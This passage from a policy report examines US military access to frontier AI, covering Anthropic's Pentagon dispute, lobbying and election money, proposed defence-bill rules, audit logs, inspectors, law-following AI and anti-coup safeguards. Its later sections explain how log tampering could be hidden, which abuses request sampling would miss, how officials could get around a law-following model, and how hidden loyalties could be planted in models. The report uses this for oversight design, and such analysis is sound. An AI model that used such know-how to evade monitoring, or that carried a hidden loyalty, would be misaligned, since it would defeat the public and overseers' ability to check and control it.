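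The companies could all end up refusing if they followed a common industry standard or if their employees demanded the same limits. An explicit pact would be legally risky because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to turn a customer away. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that exchange information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), but that protection might not cover a joint refusal to sell.

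Punishing one company could make the others more willing, as in the last row, but it could also drive some of them out of defence work. Metz reports that Sam Altman told the Pentagon the label would have a chilling effect on its relations with the technology industry. If two of the five companies stayed away and the other three each still refused with probability 0.8, the government's chance of getting its term would fall to 49 percent.

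The Pentagon had four developers under contract when it made its demand. Anthropic refused, xAI agreed, and OpenAI and Google agreed with some limits. This supports the idea that a determined buyer will find a willing developer. But the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's ban on tracking Americans with purchased data even though it already had xAI, so the least restrictive terms don't always win. It evidently wanted more than one good model enough to accept some limits.

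### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic could afford to lose its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, which had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. Even the full amount would have averaged only $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the company's annual revenue rate of $14 billion in February 2026 (recent revenue scaled up to a full year).

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors was a far more serious threat. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, are defence contractors and supply much of the computing that Claude needs. If the ban had stood as Hegseth wrote it, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

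Ordinary customers would have faced the same choice. If companies providing, say, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue had left to protect their own defence contracts, Anthropic would have lost $1.4 billion a year, seven times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the ban on commercial activity "flatly illegal", and the government later conceded that no statute allowed it. But a customer deciding in early March whether to renew its subscription had to guess how long the courts would take, so the company could lose business in the meantime even if the threat was likely to fail in court.

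The reward for cooperating could also grow. Palantir's contract for Maven had a ceiling of $480 million in 2024 and about $1.3 billion a year later, according to Barchart (2026). A separate Army agreement allows up to $10 billion in purchases over ten years. A developer might accept loose terms on a small prototype, hoping to win a contract of that size later. Such contracts probably tempt a start-up, or a company that depends on government work, more than a developer with billions in commercial sales.

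### What the companies lobbied about

US companies that lobby the federal government must disclose each quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which bodies they contacted. The table gives totals in millions of dollars, with a range where published counts differ.

| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Subjects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 13.1 | Children's online safety, privacy, energy |
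| Google (Alphabet) | 13.1–16.6 | 6.5–9.4 | Children's online safety, copyright, chips |
| Microsoft | 9.4–10.1 | 5.3–5.6 | AI in education, tax, digital trade |
| Palantir | About 9.0 | 4.1 (in-house only) | Defence bills, Army intelligence, software procurement |
| Nvidia | 4.9–6.0 | About 2.6 | Export controls, competition, quantum computing |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 3.5 | Export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards, Pentagon procurement |
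| OpenAI | Just under 3.0 | 2.2 | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

Most of the 2026 amounts come from Issue One, Tech Oversight and two Axios reports, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Palantir's 2026 amount comes from Legis1 (2026). The 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Raw Story and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter of 2026, when Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae reported that each amount was a company record.

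Very little AI lobbying is visibly about military access. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025, but that count includes lobbying on self-driving vehicles and data centres. Companies also report a single total for all the subjects they lobby on, so outsiders cannot tell how much they spent on any one of them.

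Anthropic is the developer that most clearly lobbied about the terms of military use. Its filing for the first quarter of 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), lists Pentagon procurement, supply chain risk, "acceptable use policy" and provisions on acceptable use in the next defence bill. It also reports contacts with Congress and the White House. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that a filing doesn't show which side a company took, but Anthropic was fighting to keep its limits on military use at the time, so it is unlikely to have been lobbying against them.

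OpenAI disclosed much less on the subject. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, mentions neither defence nor any contact with the Pentagon. In the next quarter, when OpenAI signed its classified agreement, it again reported lobbying on AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026), which tracks corporate influence on government. It also paid Miller Strategies, a lobbying firm whose founder was finance chair of Trump's inaugural committee. The same firm lobbied the Pentagon for Palantir on defence policy and spending, the Revolving Door Project reports. OpenAI therefore had a well-connected lobbyist, but this doesn't show that it asked for looser terms or needed help to get its contract.

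Palantir fits the argument better. It lobbied on defence budgets and on how the Pentagon buys software, and it has large contracts for that software. But Palantir mostly supplies the software that connects models to soldiers, and it can profit from Maven whether the model inside is Claude or Grok. It therefore has less reason to care about a developer's red lines, unless they make its own product harder to sell.

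Companies probably did influence the rules on state access in two cases. According to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI backed the June order on early government access to new models and worked on it with the White House. That order let developers decline. GSA also narrowed its purchasing clause after companies objected. In both cases the companies kept some control over their models, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

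### Election money

Two networks of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), it had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

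Anthropic gave its money to a linked non-profit on condition that the group not use it for electioneering, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network, according to an investigation by The Intercept summarised in Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). The condition may limit campaign spending less than it seems to, because money for a group's other work can free up donations for campaigning. Public First also received millions from undisclosed donors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

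NDTV Profit reported after the election that Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of those races still undecided. Leading the Future's win rate was higher partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost 35 percent to 39 percent. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. The result doesn't suggest that either network could win a seat through spending alone. Some winners also weren't reliable allies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the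 network's funders oppose.

Both networks also accounted for a small share of election spending. UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (2026) reports that AI groups had spent about $62 million by the end of October, roughly 2 percent of all independent spending on congressional races.

The two sides argued mainly about whether states may regulate AI and how strict the federal rules should be. Many of their advertisements didn't mention AI at all, let alone the Pentagon. But if Congress passes no law on military AI, Hegseth's contract term stays in place, and blocking a bill is easier than passing one. A network that makes lawmakers nervous about any AI regulation could therefore help preserve loose military terms without campaigning for them.

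Elon Musk, the biggest individual donor, put about $446 million into the election. He also owns xAI, a Pentagon supplier that accepted any lawful use of its AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about half of the money went to Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. A donor on that scale can presumably get a hearing at the Pentagon, but xAI also offered the terms the Pentagon was asking for, which is enough to explain the deal.

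### Officials, officers and shareholders

People who move between the Pentagon and its suppliers could influence the terms of AI access without much of that influence appearing in lobbying reports. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, now leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of the seven lobbyists listed in Anthropic's filing was a special assistant at the Pentagon until January 2025. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that Palantir has hired former staff of the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress. It also reports that people have moved between Palantir and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military operations.

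A former official may know which clauses the Pentagon's lawyers will contest and which they will accept, and could use that knowledge to write a stronger limit or to make a weak one look strong. Connections can also hurt a company. Trump officials held it against Anthropic that it had hired several Biden administration officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute.

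In June 2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on new technology: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief. These advisers can learn what the Army wants before it asks for bids, which is a conflict of interest even if they never discuss their employers' products. But Anthropic and Google had nobody in the group, and in July both received Pentagon awards with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's.

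Officials' investments can also create conflicts of interest. Stephen Miller, a White House deputy chief of staff, disclosed in 2025 that his family held between $100,001 and $250,000 of Palantir shares. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that would directly affect their own investments or those of a spouse or minor child, though it exempts the president. No public evidence connects Miller's shares to the limits in any AI contract. The prospect of a profit for the president's son did not protect Anthropic. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the company because of the dispute.

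### Protest and self-interest

Employees can make developers less willing to agree to permissive terms. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of staff signed a petition. In 2026 Greg Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from OpenAI staff over the campaign against Bores. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so a company has reason to listen to them.

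Companies don't always give way to employee protests. In April 2024 Google fired 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, and kept the contract. OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in 2026, but Google still signed its classified deal the following month. Even a successful protest may only change which company supplies the government. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Claude later became part of the system.

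Anthropic's refusal is the clearest evidence that money doesn't decide everything. It gave up a contract and risked billions in other revenue to keep two bans. Its victory in California also made one kind of penalty harder to use, but in September the appeals court in Washington upheld its exclusion under FASCSA, a ruling Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The Pentagon still got models on looser terms from other suppliers. The argument therefore doesn't hold for every supplier, but it is closer to right about what a rich and determined buyer can get.

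In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. On this view, Anthropic wants strict safety laws because it can afford to comply with them and smaller competitors can't.

The charge is somewhat persuasive where Anthropic's safety proposals would also help its business. Its lobbying report lists export controls and distillation, and tighter rules on either would hurt Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. The company may still sincerely believe that the rules would make AI safer.

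Sacks's theory explains the red lines less well. They did not stop any competitor from selling to the Pentagon, and Anthropic lost its own place there because of them. The company may have gained customers who admired its stand, but it could hardly have expected enough of them to make up for a ban that threatened its business with every defence contractor.

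## What rules have been proposed for state access?

A government can usually find another supplier, so one developer's refusal achieves little unless other rules back it up. The main proposals would give control to Congress, officials outside the chain of command, the model itself, or the companies that supply it.

| Proposal | Limit it would restore | Who could evade it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
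| Laws on military AI | The contract's, for every supplier at once | Government lawyers, and agencies the law doesn't cover | Slower operations |
| Inspectors, logs and second approvals | Someone's ability to see and stop use, though not the developer's | A president who controls the inspectors | Delay, and a log worth stealing |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | The safeguards | Anyone who can retrain the model or lie to it | Wrong refusals |
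| Replaceable models | None | Not applicable | Testing every model |
| Access tiers | Timing and safeguards | An office that uses its access for something else | Small agencies wait |
| Common terms among developers | The contract's | A developer that stays out | Legal risk under competition law |

### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so a law on military AI would most likely be passed as part of one. Such a law would narrow what "any lawful use" allows, even for suppliers that never asked for limits, but it wouldn't put a developer's red lines back into its contract.

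The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the department's own directive on autonomous weapons. The bill is more specific than the directive about what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the targets it selected and the logic behind each choice.

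The committee would also put the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop the review on its own. The law would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses, and its testing office would check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

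The Senate bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That wording appears to bar a Pentagon agency from using AI to name the owners of 50,000 phones. However, the Arms Control Association finds the bill's surveillance protections less specific than those in rival bills. A defence bill of this kind also binds the Pentagon but not the FBI, which could buy the same data.

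The committee leaves many decisions to the Pentagon. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and wants the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. A June text that appears to be that bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) has the defense secretary sort each system by the level of human judgment it needs. The secretary could still decide, for example, that 40 drones hunting vehicles in a stretch of desert need no human judgment beyond that of a commander who chose the area and can call them back.

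The House proposals would instead require the Pentagon to update its own policies, including the directive, according to the House Armed Services Committee's May summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The new policies would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement and audits, but the Pentagon would choose the standards. President Trump had already ordered an update of the directive, so the requirement would add little except the force of law. Another section is meant to get new models onto Pentagon platforms faster.

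The House passed its FY 2027 defense policy bill on 22 July, and the bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The lawyer Brown notes in *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD* that the original proposal protected people who disclose problems but left other details vague. That protection could matter a great deal, because an official or contractor may be the only person who can reveal misuse on a classified network.

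Congress has not yet agreed on a final bill, so none of the proposed AI provisions is settled. The Senate failed to open debate on its version in July, by 50 votes to 46, after Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action against Iran. In the second half of November, committee negotiators were still working on a compromise, and Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). The AI provisions could therefore fail because of a dispute over spending. If Congress doesn't enact a bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

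### Bills that go further

Several lawmakers, most of them Democrats, have introduced bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would explicitly prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, as the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) explains. It would also restrict lethal weapons that act without human involvement. These two limits are close to Anthropic's two red lines. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI in targeting or launching nuclear weapons.

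Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), most closely matches how the military reportedly uses frontier models now. It covers semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", and assigns accountable individuals to each one, so a court-martial or an inspector would know whom to question about a bad strike. The Pentagon might argue that a chatbot that drafts a target list isn't part of a weapon system, so the bill would be better if it covered that case explicitly.

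A bipartisan House bill from July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The word "or" weakens this considerably, because oversight alone would be enough, and a person can oversee 40 drones by watching them on a screen without approving anything. The bill is tougher on targets, and for five years would require commanders to verify every AI-generated target with a source that isn't AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

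The staffing that rule requires looks manageable. The Pentagon reportedly struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If each check took 30 minutes (an invented figure), 1,000 checks would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The delay is a bigger problem, because a truck-mounted missile launcher can leave within half an hour. Non-AI sources are also getting harder to define, because software has already sorted most of the drone footage an analyst sees.

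Small Wars Journal (2026) raises the general objection that enemies may not accept the limits Americans adopt, and that restraint may do more harm than good if it only makes US forces slower and more vulnerable. This is a serious argument against slowing down defensive weapons and a good reason for the missile defence exemption, but it doesn't apply to a ban on profiling Americans at home.

### Congress after January

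Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee when Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January. Reed co-wrote the text that the current Senate bill follows, and as chair he would oversee the bill's replacement. Adam Smith, in line to chair the House committee, wants more public testimony from officials and plans to examine contracts awarded to private companies. He could do that without passing a law, and might make more of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements public.

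New legislation is harder. By mid-November Democrats and their allies had at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats. They would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and, if everyone voted, 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes to override a veto. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill in January 2021, but many Republicans voted for the override. A limit that Republicans have already accepted in committee probably has a better chance than Slotkin's stricter one.

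### Inspectors, logs and second signatures

A law on secret systems needs someone who can check whether officials follow it. Last year's defence act already provides for a framework to assess and oversee the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but the framework doesn't necessarily let an outsider see the prompts.

Logs could do that if nobody can change them without being detected. In one common design, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone edits or deletes an entry, the later codes stop matching. The operator could hide the change by recalculating those codes, so a separate body, such as a court, has to keep copies of the codes as the log grows.

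Inspectors could detect routine abuses by reading a random sample of requests. Suppose a network handles a million requests a day, and one office asks for profiles of 60 protest organisers every morning. Inspectors who read 1,000 random requests a day would have about an 83 percent chance of seeing at least one of the profiles within 30 days. At a minute per request, that is about 17 hours of reading a day, or work for two or three people. They would have only one chance in a thousand of seeing a request that someone made once, so sampling is better at detecting routine abuses than a sudden coup.

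It also works only if the system records every request automatically, because auditors miss requests that aren't logged, as they did with the filtered Section 702 searches. But a complete record of what the military asks its AI would be a valuable target for foreign spies.

The inspector's limited independence is a bigger weakness. In January 2025 President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. An inspector who reports to Congress or a court would be harder to remove, though the executive would fight over how much that inspector could see.

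Requiring two officials to approve ordinary work would slow it too much, but the rule suits rare and dangerous steps, such as switching off a model's safeguards, copying its weights or giving a small group sole use of it. The second approval adds little if the same boss appoints both officials. A judge or an inspector would be a better choice for anything aimed at people inside the country.

Congressional committees with access to classified information can demand documents and cut off funding, but their members can't freely tell the public what they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government had secretly reinterpreted the Patriot Act, but he couldn't say how. Americans found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting their phone records in bulk. Reports to a committee would work better if the law also required the government to publish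 its legal interpretations, with operational details removed.

### A model that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen" that are loyal to their boss and indifferent to the law. The threat of prison can't deter an AI agent as it can a human official, so they would build the restraint into its design. They would also have the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and they think this matters most when the agents do government work.

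This is the only proposal that deals directly with a loyal robot army. It should also be easier for the Pentagon to accept than a developer's red lines. Hegseth asked for models free from constraints on *lawful* military uses, and a model that refused only unlawful orders would meet that request, at least in principle.

A model often can't determine what is lawful. Even lawyers disagree about whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location records. A model that defers to the government's lawyers would approve whatever they approve, while one that decides for itself would give its developer's reading of the Constitution an authority nobody voted for. Facts are just as hard to establish. A strike on a truck may be legal if the truck is carrying rockets and a crime if it is carrying refugees, and the model has only the reports of the officer and the sensors.

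American military law requires soldiers to treat an order as lawful unless it is plainly criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An AI model could use the same standard. It would refuse to fire on unarmed protesters, and in doubtful cases it would ask a second person and record the answer. The standard seems worth having because it might stop a massacre, though it wouldn't stop a clever surveillance programme.

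A model that wrongly refuses during an attack can get its own side killed, and the Pentagon told the courts it feared this from Claude. A narrow standard for refusal reduces wrong refusals but can't eliminate them, and nobody has published error rates from realistic military conditions. For a ship's missile defences, where an unlawful order is unlikely and seconds count, it may be better to leave refusals out and rely on limits on what the weapon can aim at.

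A determined official can get around a model's training to follow the law by splitting an unlawful task into harmless pieces, telling the model it is an exercise, or retraining it if he holds the weights. Law-following AI therefore depends on someone other than the official controlling the weights and checking the logs.

### Replaceable models and tiers of access

The Pentagon's preferred supply reform is to make every model replaceable. Hegseth ordered this in January, and Wei and Shu would go further by having the state control the rules for what models refuse to do. U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section on competition in AI procurement and another on including alternative models in the Pentagon's generative AI platform.

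Making models replaceable doesn't restore a limit on the state, and it weakens a developer's threat to withhold the next version. But it does reduce the danger from a supplier planting a hidden loyalty in its model, because a rival's model may detect the odd behaviour and the military can keep working while it investigates. The drawback is that testers must approve every model separately, and prompts and tools that staff have tuned to one model may work badly with another.

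Under a system of access tiers, each office's access would depend on how much it needs and how well outsiders can check on it. An office that books travel would get the ordinary model. CISA might get a strong hacking model early and with fewer refusals, provided it logged its requests and told software makers about the flaws it found. The NSA has as great a need, but outsiders would find it much harder to check on, so it might have to accept an outside inspector or use the newest model only for tests.

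Tiered access fits the evidence better than a single rule for "the government", because the benefits and dangers differ widely between agencies. Developers already do something similar when they vet cyber defenders, but they mainly judge who the user is, and accountability is harder to assess than identity. An agency can also get access for defence and use it for attack. A town council or rural hospital may lack the staff to apply. Whoever assigns the tiers would have a lot of power over both agencies and companies, so at least the criteria should be public.

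### Could developers agree on common terms?

The leading developers could sign an agreement to refuse the same uses, but that would be legally risky.

It is unclear whether US competition law would let AI developers jointly refuse to build mass surveillance, because their case would fall between two Supreme Court rulings. In 1990 the court ruled against trial lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more, even though their customer was a government and better pay might have improved the defence of poor people. The lawyers wanted money, however, whereas in 1982 the court had protected a boycott of white merchants by black citizens in Mississippi who were demanding civil rights. The developers would be competitors dealing with a customer, like the lawyers, but their demand wouldn't be about price. Few company lawyers would want to test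 the question in court, especially against a government that also enforces competition law.

Companies have safer ways to get part of the same result. Each can independently copy another's published terms, as long as they don't agree to do so. They can work with a standards body to define "autonomous weapon" and "mass surveillance", which would also address the Pentagon's complaint that suppliers define them differently. Competition law also generally lets rivals lobby together, so they could jointly ask Congress to ban a use even if they couldn't legally agree among themselves to refuse sales for it.

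Congress could also exempt an agreement between AI companies on safety terms from antitrust law. The agreement would have to be narrow, since companies allowed to coordinate on ethics will be tempted to coordinate on other things. Even then, xAI would have little reason to sign, and open-weight models would still be available to anyone.

### What Davidson and colleagues would add

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards specifically against a coup. Some are for developers and some for governments, and existing arrangements match them unevenly.

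| Safeguard they propose | What exists in the United States |
|---|---|
| Rules in model design and government contracts against helping with coups | Published contract terms deal with surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions |
| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | The Pentagon tests models before approval; the known outside tests focus on hacking and safeguards |
| Security strong enough to stop tampering and theft | A detailed standard since May 2026, but companies' actual security levels are secret |
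| Sharing strong models widely enough that no small group has sole use | Staged release, with up to 30 days' early access for the government |
| Military AI from several suppliers | Agreements with eight companies for classified networks |
| No one person directing enough military AI to seize power | No known public rule |
| Oversight of AI projects by both the executive and the legislature | Voluntary testing before release; some reports to Congress |

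The Pentagon has done the most to secure several suppliers, the one safeguard it wanted anyway, and the least on safeguards that would constrain its own leaders. Giving the government 30 days of early access even works against such constraints.

Developers could adopt the first two safeguards without waiting for Congress. An audit for hidden loyalties should also appeal to the Pentagon, which told a court that it feared secret changes to Claude. Developers would have to give up some privacy, because auditors would need to see training data and code. Nobody yet knows how often an audit would find a well-hidden loyalty.

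The rule against one person controlling too much military AI is the hardest to write. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so a law barring him from directing a large share of the military's machines would probably fail in court. Congress has more freedom over what it pays for. It could refuse to fund autonomous weapons unless control of them is divided among separate commands and any order to use them inside the country needs confirmation from several officers, each of whom can refuse. A president could replace those officers, but he would have to do it openly and one at a time, giving others a chance to notice.
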